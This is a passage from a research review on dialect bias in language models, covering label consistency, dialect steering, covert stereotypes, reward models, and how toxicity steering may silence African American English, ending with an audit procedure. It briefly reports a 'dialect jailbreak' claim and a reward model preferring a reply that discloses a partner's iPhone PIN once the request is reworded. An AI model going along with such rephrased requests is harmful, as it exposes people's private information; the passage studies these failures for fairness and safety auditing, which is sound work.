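Suppose 100 posts have natural back-translations, and a model gives both African American English versions the same label for 80 of them. If the standard version also gets that label for 64 of those 80, cDGI is 64/80 = 0.8. A model whose labels never depended on dialect would score 1.

The scores were 0.866 for Gemma-3, 0.827 for Phi-4, 0.815 for Mistral, 0.792 for Phi-3, 0.583 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.525 for Llama-3.1-70B. Taken at face value, Llama's score means that its label depends on the dialect for almost half of these posts.

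That is probably too harsh on Llama. It gave all three versions the same label in 27.8% of triplets, and its cDGI without the naturalness filter was 0.561. Dividing the first figure by the second implies that it gave the two African American English versions the same label only about 50% of the time. It gave the original and the standard version the same label 47% of the time, which is hardly lower. So Llama seems to change its label often whether or not the rewording changes the dialect, and the same calculation gives a similar result for DeepSeek-R1.

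The other four models look different. Gemma-3's outputs matched about 95% of the time between the two African American English versions and 85% of the time across dialects. For Phi-3, the figures were about 97% and 78%. These gaps could come from the dialect or from a change in tone that the back-translation kept.

The standard translations may sound more cheerful than the originals. A separate sentiment classifier trained on tweets labeled 4,440 of them positive, compared with 3,392 of the originals. Gemini may have softened the posts, or the classifier may underestimate positive sentiment in African American English.

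### Steering along a dialect direction

The researchers then took the last-token activations from 7,000 pairs of contexts, computed the difference between the two dialects' means at every layer, and rescaled each difference to length one. The resulting dialect direction points from Standard American English towards African American English. Since the pairs match in meaning, it should capture mainly dialect, along with any other differences between raw tweets and Gemini's prose.

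To choose the layers, they used a method called causal tracing on 1,200 other tweets:

1. They added random noise to the model's input at the tokens that carry dialect features, such as "ain't".
2. They reran the model and restored the original activation at one layer and one token.
3. They measured how far this raised the probability of the African American English continuation relative to the standard one.

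They picked the four layers where restoring the activation helped most, and weighted each layer by how much it helped. While the model ran, they changed the activation of every token at those four layers:

h' = h + αwv

Here v is the dialect direction at that layer and w is the layer's weight. With the plus sign, steering moves the model towards African American English. The researchers chose the steering strength, α, separately for each model on 1,000 pairs, then ran the final test on 2,000 new pairs. The middle columns of the table show how often each model picked the African American English continuation after a context in that dialect. The last two columns show its perplexity on standard continuations after standard contexts.

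| Model | Matching choices, unsteered | Matching choices, steered | Standard perplexity, unsteered | Standard perplexity, steered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-4 | 39.3% | 58.3% | 26.7 | 27.9 |
| Phi-3 | 32.6% | 56.9% | 20.6 | 24.6 |
| Mistral | 29.5% | 50.1% | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.8% | 66.2% | 28.1 | 28.3 |
| Gemma-3 | 42.9% | 61.0% | 56.3 | 56.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 41.3% | 65.4% | 15.5 | 15.7 |

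Matching choices rose by 18 to 24 percentage points in every model. After standard contexts, the rate at which the models chose the standard continuation changed by no more than three points. Perplexity on African American English fell by between 3.5% and 13.3%, while perplexity on Standard American English rose by less than 5% in five models and by 19.4% in Phi-3.

Stronger steering did more damage. At α = 1, Phi-4's perplexity on the validation pairs rose from 26.5 to 45.2 for standard text and from 121.9 to 140.3 for African American English.

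The unsteered figures don't fit well with the earlier test. Gemma-3 chose the matching continuation 63.4% of the time in that test but 42.9% in this one, so steering only brought it back to about its earlier level. The researchers say the two tests used different sets of tweets, but the margin of error on 2,000 pairs is only about two points, so something else probably differed as well. The gains are still informative because the steered and unsteered figures come from the same pairs.

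The best evidence about actual writing comes from three native speakers who compared steered and unsteered continuations of 200 posts without knowing which was which. On average, they judged the steered version a better match for the writer's dialect in 73.0% of pairs and the unsteered version in 9.8%. They judged the steered version more natural in 63.3% of pairs and the unsteered version in 10.6%. The raters belonged to the research team, which could have biased their judgments, but the blind comparison reduces that risk.

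They also flagged 35.2% of the *unsteered* continuations as exaggerated or stereotyped, compared with 5.1% of the steered ones. So these models sometimes imitate the dialect badly rather than turn it into standard prose. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that text in the dialect by Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-27B and GPT-4o-mini tended towards stereotypes of African Americans, but had a more positive tone than text by human writers. If a model steered away from toxicity writes unnaturally cheerful African American English, it may have done so before steering.

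The July study shows that dialect is steerable in all six models. Steering the traced layers lowered the preference score by 7% to 21%, and steering the four middle layers instead lowered it in every model, by about 2% to 12%. These results add to the tweet experiment by Singh and colleagues, which covered only the last layer.

If a toxicity direction has a component along this dialect direction, subtracting it could plausibly push the writing towards Standard American English. But the researchers tested no toxicity direction, so they did not measure how much, if at all, one overlaps with the dialect direction. They also steered only towards African American English. They warn that reversing the direction could amplify the bias, which seems likely, but they report no results for it.

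### Judgments about the writer

A model can also treat the dialect as evidence about the writer. Valentin Hofmann and others published the best-known test of this in *Nature* in 2024. They adapted the matched-guise technique, in which sociolinguists play listeners the same message in different accents and ask what the speaker is like. They mainly used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a Standard American English version with the same meaning. They gave a model one version at a time and measured the probability it assigned to various traits as descriptions of the author. They also tested texts whose meanings did not match, because people who speak differently often talk about different things.

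*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models were more likely to associate people who wrote tweets in African American English with words such as "dirty" and "lazy". According to the abstract, which the Inclusive Design Research Centre reproduces, these hidden stereotypes were more negative than any that experiments had recorded in people. When race came up openly, the same models described African Americans much more positively. In hypothetical decisions based only on how people speak, the models were also more likely to give speakers of the dialect less prestigious jobs, convict them of crimes and sentence them to death.

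The models did not sentence any real people, and a decision based on one tweet is very different from a real trial or job application. But the contrast between open and hidden attitudes matters for auditing, because a developer who asked a model about Black Americans and got polite answers would learn little about how it responds to African American English.

Kondapally and colleagues asked three models to rate each tweet in the same 2,019 pairs from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, including politeness, aggression and intelligence. They measured the gap between dialects with Cohen's d, the average difference divided by the spread of the differences, where 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. When the models saw one tweet at a time, most gaps were small to moderate. Articulation had one of the largest gaps, roughly 0.6 to 0.7 in favour of Standard American English.

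The gaps grew when the models were given both versions side by side. In DeepSeek-V3, d increased by about 52% on average and was large for eleven of the twelve traits. The increase was less consistent in other Llama models. Some of the difference in articulation may be a fair response to the text, because crowdworkers wrote the standard versions and probably tidied up the spelling, but this explains differences in politeness or aggression less well.

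The comparison may also mix up race with prestige, because African American English is both associated with Black speakers and widely looked down on. Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji tried to separate the two by adding Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. As Dalhousie News reported in *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026), they tested ten open models on 260 groups of sentences with the same meaning, in scenarios about choosing tenants, neighbours and roommates. They found the models can attach different stereotypes to different dialects.

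### Do reward models penalise the dialect?

Some of these preferences may come from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Developers often train a reward model on people's choices between responses, then use its scores to teach the chatbot which responses to give. If the reward model gives lower scores to African American English, the chatbot may learn to avoid it.

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with one response that people preferred (or that a stronger model had written) and one worse response. A rule-based program then translated the prompts and responses into African American English. After translation, the reward models picked the better response less often, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One reward model correctly picked a refusal when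 a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, but picked the response that gave the number when the question became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

All 17 also scored the standard versions of responses higher than the translated ones, with d between 0.44 and 1.03. They did so even when the prompt was in African American English. But a program that applies rules to standard text can produce sentences no one would say. In an earlier validation of one of the program's two components, students who spoke the dialect rated its output only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness. The low rewards might therefore reflect clumsy writing rather than the dialect.

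The result on human writing supports that doubt. Mire and colleagues also scored 2,365 pairs made from real tweets, online posts and transcribed speech. On these pairs, nine reward models significantly preferred African American English, six preferred Standard American English and two showed no clear preference. This test isn't decisive either, because the texts had no prompts, which is unusual for reward model input.

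Yang's more recent results are also mixed. Reward models gave higher scores to isolated words found only in African American English than to words found only in Standard American English. When they scored whole pieces of reasoning, the penalty for the dialect varied with the task and the model. Reward models probably push chatbots away from African American English in some settings, but the evidence is too uneven to show that they generally do.

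### Hearing anger that isn't there

The link most relevant to toxicity is between dialect and hostility, since it can bias a direction even when every label is correct.

Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, tested emotion-detection systems on 875 tweets from Los Angeles, about half of which had many features of African American English. For that half, the correct answers came only from three African American annotators who speak the dialect. Among tweets without anger, SpanEmo, a popular classifier, wrongly detected it in 60% of those with many dialect features and 25% of the others. All four of the stronger systems wrongly detected anger at more than twice the rate in the dialect tweets. GPT-4o-mini had the largest ratio, at 2.8, and also missed joy four times as often in those tweets.

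SpanEmo's 60% partly reflects a lenient threshold, because the researchers counted an emotion as present whenever its score reached 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The labels also rest on only one or two annotators for each tweet in the dialect. But the same pattern appeared in quite different kinds of systems, so one threshold is unlikely to explain it.

Swearing seems to be part of the explanation, as it was for toxicity classifiers. Features such as the "-ass" suffix and the n-word were more strongly associated with the emotion labels from the systems and outside annotators than with those from in-group annotators. This makes it more plausible that a model's representation of hostility overlaps with its representation of the dialect, but Dorn and colleagues measured labels and did not look for the overlap in activations.

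### What safety training changes

Hofmann's team found that training on human feedback did not remove the hidden prejudice, even though the models' responses expressed positive views when race came up openly. Perhaps safety training mostly makes responses more cautious when race is mentioned explicitly.

*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) directly compared the effects of stated identity and dialect. Gemma-3-12B was given about 2,200 sentence openings on race, gender, religion and politics and asked for a short response to each. The user either said he was a Black man and a sales executive, or said nothing about himself but wrote the instruction in African American English. The model evaded the task 630 times without openly refusing when the user stated his identity, and 116 times when the instruction was in dialect. A second model, Qwen-3-VL-8B, never refused.

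Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that the dialect gets past the model's safeguards. Their control condition, a plain instruction in Standard American English with no personal details, suggests otherwise, because it led to 95 evasions, slightly fewer than the dialect did. The self-description increased evasions, including for users who said they were white or Singaporean (848 between them). Many of these responses asked for the full prompt, which might reflect confusion as much as caution. The test also used only one dialect instruction, which began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this". The results give little reason to think that safety training makes this model either stricter or laxer with speakers of the dialect.

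One result suggests that safety training can even reduce the difference in treatment. In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025) gave seven models exam questions in Standard American English and African American English, and asked for explanations in Standard American English. All seven were less accurate on the African American English questions. GPT-4's accuracy on social science, for instance, fell from 85.3% to 71.1%. The models' explanations were also simpler, scoring 4.6 to 11.2 points higher on a 0-to-100 readability scale where higher means easier.

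Some of the lost accuracy comes from the translation, which a language model produced. In one question about computing, "It cannot call procedures" became "It can't holler at procedures". But Yang also found accuracy gaps in every family of models tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on problems that speakers of the dialect had rewritten themselves.

Zhou and colleagues then compared the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B with an "uncensored" version that lacks its safeguards, using questions in African American English. Accuracy was almost the same, at 47.8% and 47.3%, but the readability score rose from 57.3 to 63.6. They conclude that the safeguards had limited how much the model simplified its answers for speakers of the dialect, so removing them made the bias worse.

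That conclusion needs a comparison they did not run. If the uncensored model also writes simpler explanations for questions in Standard American English, the gap between dialects may not have grown.

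## What happens to minority speech when a model is steered away from toxicity?

In the closest direct test, from 2021, four ways of making the language model GPT-2 less toxic, including an early form of steering, all made it worse at continuing text in African American English. Nobody seems to have published a similar test of a current toxicity direction. Papers on current methods mostly report toxicity scores, perplexity on Wikipedia text and sometimes general knowledge, none of which would reveal a loss of dialect. Any claim about what current steering does to minority speech is therefore an inference from the older results and from how the methods work.

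### The test on GPT-2

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, worked with GPT-2 medium, which has about 355 million parameters. They used Civil Comments to set up four methods:

- DAPT continues the model's training on harmless comments only.
- PPLM, the Plug and Play method from 2020, trains a toxicity classifier on the model's activations and uses it to adjust those activations while the model writes.
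- GeDi combines the model's word probabilities with those of a second, smaller model trained on harmless text.
- Filtering generates ten continuations and keeps the one that the classifier scores as least toxic.

Only PPLM edits activations. To see how close it is to subtracting a fixed direction, suppose the classifier is a linear probe with weights w, and it gives the current text a probability p of being toxic. The step that raises the log-probability of "harmless" fastest is

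h' = h − ηpw

where η sets the size of the step. This is the usual subtraction with a strength that grows with p. If the classifier gives a harmless post in African American English a p of 0.4 and a similar standard post a p of 0.1, the first post gets a push four times as large. PPLM itself is more elaborate, because it repeats the step several times for each token and recalculates the direction each time.

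Xu and colleagues first measured perplexity on three sets of harmless tweets: standard tweets, versions of the same tweets in African American English, and 1,000 others containing identity terms such as "gay" or "Muslim". Under PPLM, perplexity rose 2.1-fold on the standard tweets and 4.3-fold on those with identity terms. It also rose more on the African American English versions than on the standard tweets.

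Stronger detoxification widened the gap between the dialects. Before any detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on the standard tweets. As the researchers turned up GeDi's strength, the ratio reached almost 400. This doesn't mean the writing became 400 times worse, because perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a few words that the method makes nearly impossible can multiply it. The gap in loss grew from about 1.1 to 6.0, which is still very large. But GeDi doesn't edit activations, so this figure is weak evidence of how much damage steering would do.

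In a second test, the researchers gave each model the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect and had it write 30 more tokens. Three crowdworkers compared each detoxified continuation with one from ordinary GPT-2. All four methods reduced toxicity but usually made the writing worse. For example, more than 80% of annotators found GeDi less on-topic than GPT-2. Topic, fluency and style were all worse after prompts in African American English than after standard ones. The difference was largest for topic, where crowdworkers preferred GeDi's continuations half as often after the African American English prompts.

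In one pair of prompts, the writer confronts a man who is disrespecting a woman and mentions being a virgin. Ordinary GPT-2 continued both versions with crude sexual remarks. The detoxified PPLM model continued the standard version with "in order to get him to leave me alone" and the African American English version with "in heaven and he was like, 'Oh you're from Michigan'". Detoxification removed the sexual remarks from both, but only the continuation of the standard version made sense.

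### Other explanations for the gap

The dialect prompt in that example contains the n-word where the standard one has "guy". Some of the damage may therefore come from the reclaimed slur rather than the dialect's grammar, and the test can't separate the two.

The methods were also trained on news comments but tested on tweets. Xu and colleagues think this explains part of why perplexity rose even on standard tweets. It could also explain part of the gap, if tweets in African American English look less like news comments than the standard versions do. The comparison for identity terms is weaker still because those tweets were not matched pairs, so they may differ from the standard tweets in subject and tone as well as in the groups they name.

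Some of the harm probably also went unmeasured because the researchers used Perspective to pick out the harmless tweets. Perspective over-flags African American English and words for gay people, so it probably excluded many of the harmless tweets that detoxification would have damaged most.

The way the researchers chose training comments may have strengthened the link between dialect and toxic labels. To avoid unclear cases, they dropped every comment that between 10% and 50% of raters had called toxic. In the earlier invented example, each rater has a 34% chance of calling a harmless post in African American English toxic. With ten raters, such a post has about a 10% chance of getting at most one toxic vote and being kept as a harmless example. It has about an 8% chance of getting six or more and being kept as a toxic one. Otherwise, it is dropped. Nearly half of the harmless dialect posts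 that remain would then be labeled toxic. If each rater had only a 10% chance of misjudging a post, almost none of the remaining posts would be mislabeled. Nobody has checked whether the selection rule had this effect in Civil Comments.

Xu and colleagues blame the damage on biased labels, but they didn't test this by training any of the methods on corrected labels. GPT-2 was already much worse at African American English, and perhaps any disturbance to a model does more harm to text it handles poorly.

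### A larger model and human readers

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, found a similar gap in a model with 1.4 billion parameters when they removed documents that Perspective scored as toxic from its training data. Compared with a model trained on the unfiltered data, the filtered models had a higher loss on all kinds of text, and the increase was larger for tweets in African American English than for standard tweets. They also tested PPLM, but not on dialect.

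The same experiment gives a reason to doubt that poor handling explains everything. The unfiltered model predicted text about Hispanic Americans better than text about European Americans, with a loss of 3.46 against 3.68, yet filtering worsened its predictions most for text about Hispanic Americans. A classifier that associates certain groups with toxicity would produce this pattern, but a general weakness in the model would not.

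Human raters noticed less damage than one might expect from the loss figures. They judged how comprehensible, grammatical and consistent the continuations were, and no method's ratings differed from the ordinary model's by more than about four percentage points. However, the prompts came from general web text, not from dialect speakers. The team also removed degenerate PPLM outputs, such as heavily repetitive ones, before the raters saw them.

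Perspective was more likely to flag a toxic continuation after a prompt in African American English than after a standard one, both before filtering (0.72 against 0.59) and after the strictest filtering (0.22 against 0.14). Human raters saw practically no difference between the dialects. Their average toxicity scores were 0.11 and 0.10 before filtering, and 0.02 and 0.04 afterwards, on 100 samples for each model and dialect. A developer who relied on Perspective might keep detoxifying the model to close a gap that people barely see, and further damage its handling of the dialect.

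Identity terms caused the same problem. Among the outputs that Perspective flagged, the share containing "gay" rose from 4.1% to 30.2% after the strictest filtering, partly because filtering had removed other kinds of toxic output. But when one of the researchers read 50 of the flagged outputs containing "gay", 34% seemed toxic, 32% seemed harmless and the rest were unclear.

Losing some vocabulary is not a mistake, however. Welbl and colleagues argue that a model has no group identity, so it shouldn't write reclaimed slurs even if members of the group can safely use them. They accept that this would be wrong for some applications, and a tool that continues a user's own writing might be one. Their argument doesn't justify losing habitual "be" or the word "gay".

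Some of the damage from PPLM is avoidable. In *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization*, Yang, Yi and colleagues (2022) used PPLM's toxicity classifier but had the model rewrite a continuation with a gentler edit whenever the continuation's perplexity was too high. This cut perplexity from 47.1 to 22.4 with almost no change in toxicity, so the detoxified text in 2021 may have been worse than it needed to be. However, this method is also several years old and relied on a GPT-2 model.

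### What papers on current methods measure

Many current methods still learn from Jigsaw's labels. Yang and colleagues (2024) trained their probes on Wikipedia comments from Jigsaw's competition. *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025) describes LinEAS, a method that needed only 32 toxic and 32 harmless Jigsaw sentences. It learns adjustments for many layers together, so that each adjustment reflects the effects of the others.

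*DAPI* (Cho, Kim and Ko, 2025) also used the Wikipedia comments, but learned separate directions for insults, identity hate, obscenity, threats and other toxicity. As the model writes, the method subtracts whichever direction best matches the text so far, or nothing if none matches.

*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) uses texts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web text that comes with Perspective scores. Its method, DSAS, uses a detector to scale the steering strength for each token, and can be added to other kinds of steering.

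The table gives each method's results on one model. The general knowledge score is the percentage of correct answers on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects.

| Method | Model | Toxicity | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | General knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe (Yang and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 to 0.335 | 7.0 to 15.2 | not reported |
| LinEAS | Gemma-2-2B | 13.4% to 4.0% | 14.8 to 15.5 | 53.0% to 52.2% |
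| Difference of means with DSAS | Gemma-2-2B | 18.5% to 3.5% | 14.8 to 14.8 | 53.1% to 51.8% |
| DAPI | GPT-2 Large | 0.415 to 0.089 | 18.77 to 18.78 | not reported |

The toxicity figures come from different prompts and classifiers, so we can't use them to rank the methods. None of the four papers reports its main results by dialect or speaker group. Cho and colleagues do break toxicity down by type. Their separate directions reduced it most clearly for prompts associated with identity attacks, from 0.465 to 0.139, while a single direction reduced it to 0.315. This reduction benefits the minority groups that such attacks target, but it doesn't show what happens to their own harmless speech.

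The probe roughly doubled Llama's perplexity on Wikipedia text, about as much as PPLM raised GPT-2's perplexity on harmless standard tweets. So an ordinary toxicity direction can still do considerable damage to harmless writing. The two methods that adapt to the text, DSAS and DAPI, avoid nearly all of this damage on Wikipedia by steering less on text they classify as harmless. When Cho and colleagues made DAPI subtract a direction even where none matched, perplexity rose to 21.9. A good score on Wikipedia therefore mainly shows that the detector triggers little steering there, and it might still trigger steering on a harmless post in African American English.

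Learning from 32 texts also makes the result depend on chance. In the earlier example of 1,000 posts, the share in African American English was about ten percentage points higher among posts labelled toxic than among the rest. If a researcher drew 32 posts from each group, that gap would typically vary by ten points either way. Two researchers could therefore follow the same method and get directions with very different dialect components.

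Recent toxicity-steering papers sometimes acknowledge the problem without measuring it. Makarov noted in October 2026 that detoxification can degrade harmless text by and about marginalised groups, but did not test for this. At the same strength, the paper's most effective method leaves 37% to 61% less toxicity than a difference of means. It pushes function words and punctuation less, and pushes words over-represented in toxic comments at least as hard. That is sensible for swear words, but identity terms can also be over-represented in toxic comments.

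It may be impossible to remove toxicity from a model's activations without also removing some information about the text's topic. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) found that topic alone predicted the toxicity label of RealToxicityPrompts texts 71.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If some topics that predict toxicity concern minority groups, a method that removes every clue to toxicity will also remove some information about those groups.

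The missing experiment would steer a model with a current toxicity direction and compare the effect on harmless text in the two dialects. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* is the closest recent work. It reports what was, to its researchers' knowledge, the first use of activation steering to counter bias against the dialect, but it did not test a toxicity direction.

### Three ways steering could silence speech

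A model steered away from toxicity may stop writing in a minority dialect or naming a minority group. Xu and colleagues measured something close to this in GPT-2, where the detoxified model had higher perplexity on such text, meaning that it assigned the text a lower probability. It is plausible that current toxicity directions have a similar effect, but this is an inference. Models are often more likely to produce standard wording even before steering, so weak steering could be enough to turn "be up" into "gets up".

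The inference has more direct support for identity terms. Cho and colleagues found that the words closest to DAPI's "identity hate" direction included "homosexuals", "gays", "lesbians" and "LGBT", which are mostly ordinary names for people, not slurs. DAPI subtracts the direction at the last layer, where the model scores each possible next word by comparing the activation with a vector for that word. Subtracting a direction close to the vector for "gays" therefore lowers that word's score. If DAPI selects this direction while the model is writing a harmless sentence about gay people, the model becomes less likely to name them. How often this happens is unknown.

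The model may also misread what a user writes. The off-topic continuations measured in GPT-2 show a failure after dialect prompts, but the cause could be bad reading, bad writing or both. With current methods, the risk of misreading depends on where the steering happens. Makarov shifts the activation of every token at one layer, including the prompt's tokens, so all later layers work from an altered version of the user's words. DAPI and the probe steering by Yang and colleagues act only on the last layer, after the model has processed the prompt, so they can change what the model writes next but not how it reads the prompt.

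In a conditional method, the detector may mistake harmless dialect for toxicity. This too is an inference, because researchers have often measured over-flagging in classifiers, but nobody seems to have measured how often a steering detector makes the same mistake on African American English. DSAS learns what to leave alone from 32 harmless texts, which may include no African American English. If its detector gave a harmless post a toxicity of 0.5, the post would get half the full push. But one advantage of DSAS is that developers can safely use higher strengths on ordinary text. At twice the usual strength, the harmless post would get the same push as from ordinary steering at the usual strength, and would no longer benefit from the detector.

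Refusals by unsteered models give a rough idea of what triggers other safety mechanisms. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gave GPT-5.2 neutral sentence templates about different groups. The model refused 169 in English and none in Swahili. Its refusal rate for "Black person" was 17.8%. Google's Gemini refused none in either language.

Dialect seems to affect refusals less than identity terms do. When Kondapally and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to rate the writers of single tweets, it refused 42% of the time for tweets in African American English and 39% for standard tweets, and the two other models almost never refused. Haq and Saldías found that Gemma-3-12B was less likely to refuse when users wrote in dialect than when they stated their identity. On political prompts, for example, the risk of a refusal fell from 8.2% to almost zero. These refusals come from training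 rather than a steering detector, so they are weak evidence about steering. Still, they are a reason to test identity terms and dialect separately, since a mechanism that overreacts to one may not overreact to the other.

### Why a user may not notice

Steering is harder to notice than a removed post or a refusal. When a platform removes a post, the author can see that it is gone and may be able to appeal, and a user can see when a model refuses. But if someone asks a steered model to continue the post about the brother who gets up at five, and it writes a pleasant sentence in Standard American English, nothing appears to be missing. The user sees only that response and can't know what the unsteered model would have written. Even a user who notices the change of dialect may assume that chatbots normally write that way.

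Xu and colleagues warn that speakers of African American English might have to switch to standard English to get good results, which they describe as both annoying and psychologically harmful. If many people did so, the company would receive fewer prompts in the dialect and probably fewer complaints, so it would see the problem as smaller than it is.

Developers can miss the effect even if they measure perplexity on the right text. Welbl and colleagues prove this for filters that reject some of a model's outputs. If the filter accepts even the texts it scores worst with a probability of at least ε, the loss per token on a text of n tokens can't rise by more than

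−(1/n) ln ε

If a filter rejects harmless posts in African American English 99% of the time, ε is 0.01. The filter could make a 50-token post up to 100 times less likely to appear, yet the loss would rise by at most 0.09 per token and perplexity, the usual measure of fluency, by less than 10%. The proof doesn't cover steering, but Welbl and colleagues think similar concerns apply to PPLM.

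## How can a safety direction be audited for dialect and identity bias?

An audit has to check the labels, the direction and the steered model's writing separately, because any one of them can be biased even if the others look fine. The seven steps below check them in that order. Researchers have used each kind of test before, mostly on classifiers or on directions for other behaviours, but nobody seems to have run all seven on a toxicity direction.

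1. Check the training labels for dialect and identity gaps.
2. Measure the angle between the safety direction and a dialect direction.
3. Compare the direction's scores on harmless matched pairs.
4. Steer at rising strengths and compare the increase in perplexity on dialect text with the increase on standard text.
5. Have native speakers rate the outputs without knowing which ones are steered.
6. Test reclaimed and hateful uses of the same word, so that missed abuse counts too.
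7. Compare the results with those of the unsteered model and of random directions of equal size.

The auditor should decide in advance how large a difference matters. The examples here use a margin of two percentage points, which is a judgment call, not an established standard. A difference counts as bias if its whole 95% interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) lies above the margin. The direction passes if the whole interval lies between −2 and 2 points. For any other result, the auditor needs more data.

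### The training labels

The auditor measures how much more common African American English is among the texts labelled toxic than among those labelled harmless, then does the same for each identity term and reclaimed slur. If someone can classify by dialect every text used to build the direction, the measured gap is exact for that direction. If there are too many texts to classify, native speakers will have to classify a sample.

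In the earlier example of 1,000 posts, the gap was 9.9 points. If those posts were a random sample from a larger collection, the 95% interval would be about 3.9 to 15.9 points, so the audit would count the gap as bias. Passing the audit takes more data. If African American English made up 20% of both groups, the auditor would need about 3,100 texts from each to show that the gap was under two points.

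Native speakers can also relabel some of the texts. If the gap shrinks, the original labels were causing it, and if it stays the same, the cause is how the texts were collected.

A direction can pass this step and still be biased, because the model may already link the dialect with hostility. Leaving the dialect out of the training data doesn't solve the problem either. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) audited safety filters for image generators in five varieties of English, including African American English. When they trained a text classifier only on Standard American English prompts, its false positive rate on the other varieties differed from its rate on Standard American English by an average of 11.5 percentage points, mostly because it flagged more harmless prompts in those varieties.

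### The angle with a dialect direction

The next step needs a dialect direction, d, computed from matched pairs at the same layer and token position as the safety direction, v. The cosine of the angle between them is

cos θ = (v·d) / (‖v‖‖d‖)

Braun explains that two features can change independently only if their directions are at right angles, meaning that their cosine is 0. Some overlap may be unavoidable, for instance between toxicity and negative sentiment, since toxic text is usually negative.

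The cosine alone doesn't show how far steering moves the dialect. If v has length one and d is the full difference between the two dialects' averages, steering at strength α moves an activation by this share of the distance between the dialects:

share = α cos θ / ‖d‖

In the earlier example, the cosine was 0.19, the dialects were 3 apart and the strength was 4, so the share was about 26%. At a strength of 1, it would be 6%. If d points from Standard American English towards African American English, a positive share means that subtracting v pushes text towards Standard American English. The direction counts as biased if the share is clearly above zero at the strength in use, and it passes this step if the share is near zero at every steered layer.

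A cosine near zero between the safety direction and a dialect direction is weak evidence that they are unrelated if the dialect direction is badly estimated. *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?* (2026) recomputed directions for Arabic dialects using between 1,000 and 12,000 sentence pairs and found that they stabilized by about 4,000. English dialects may need more or fewer.

One useful check is to build the same direction twice from separate halves of the data. Kuli (2026) did this for emotions in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, using Moshi, a speech model, and recordings of ten speakers. The anger direction from one half of the speakers had a cosine of 0.65 with the anger direction from the other half, and 0.60 with the direction for surprise. The overlap between anger and surprise was therefore nearly as high as the overlap between two estimates of anger, which would not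 be clear from the 0.60 alone.

Kuli also found that about a third of the apparent similarity between emotions came from using the same speakers for each. An audit could likewise overstate the similarity between two directions if both came from the same writers, or if both partly captured the difference between messy posts and tidy prose. It's safer to use different writers and sources for each direction.

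Bhattarai and Alhanai suggest another check, a signal-to-noise ratio that divides the squared distance between the two groups' averages by the variance within the groups. In simulations with a known true direction, the ratio had a correlation of 0.91 with how closely the difference of means matched that direction. A low ratio means the angle may be unreliable. But a high ratio doesn't show that a direction is free of dialect bias, because the noise in the simulations was unrelated to the labels. Dialect bias is correlated with the labels and could even raise the ratio.

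To check for identity bias, an auditor can build a direction from sentences that differ only in the group they name, or list the words closest to the safety direction. Ordinary group names near the top of the list suggest bias, as with the "identity hate" direction of Cho and colleagues. A list of obscenities is more reassuring, but it doesn't rule out dialect bias, because a list of words would not show grammatical features such as habitual "be".

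### Scores on harmless matched pairs

As in the earlier example, the auditor uses the direction as a detector and flags any text that scores above a threshold. Every text in this test is harmless, so any flag is an error.

Suppose there are 500 matched pairs of harmless texts, each with a standard version and a dialect version. The threshold flags 25 of the standard versions and 70 of the dialect versions, including both versions in 15 pairs.

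| | Dialect version flagged | Dialect version not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard version flagged | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Standard version not flagged | 55 | 420 | 475 |
| Total | 70 | 430 | 500 |

The false positive rate is 14% for the dialect and 5% for the standard, a gap of 9 percentage points. The gap comes entirely from the 65 pairs whose two versions got different results. Only the dialect version was wrongly flagged in 55 of these pairs, and only the standard version in the other 10. If dialect made no difference, the split would be about even, and the chance of one this lopsided would be less than one in a million by McNemar's test, the usual test for paired yes-or-no results.

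The standard error of the gap is

√(55 + 10 − (55 − 10)²/500) / 500 ≈ 0.0156

or about 1.56 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 5.9 to 12.1 points. All of it lies above the two-point margin, so this result counts as bias.

With only 50 pairs and the same proportions, the interval would run from about −0.7 to 18.7 points, and the auditor could not conclude anything. The direction would not pass, and it would be careless to report only that the test "found no significant bias". An example of a passing result is 10 pairs going each way out of 500, which gives a gap of zero and an interval of about −1.8 to 1.8 points.

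A gap might also arise because the detector reacts to any unusual text. Kim and colleagues controlled for this by adding random typos to each standard prompt until its representation in another model had moved as far as it did when the prompt was translated into dialect. One filter, NSFW-T, flagged 15.6% of the harmless standard prompts and 32.4% of those in African American English. Adding typos barely changed the rate for standard prompts, so general strangeness doesn't explain the gap.

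African American English raised the false positive rate of another filter, LatentGuard, by 4.3 points, but typos alone raised it by 3.1. Most of the increase for the dialect may therefore be a reaction to unusual spelling, though its speakers would still have more harmless prompts blocked. Typos are an imperfect control because they can also destroy the words that a filter looks for.

The auditor should also sort the pairs by the number of dialect features they contain, as Dorn and colleagues did for emotion detection, because a post with one feature, such as "ain't", is quite a different test from a post with six. Translation can change a post's tone as well as its dialect, but the cDGI measure described earlier reduces this problem.

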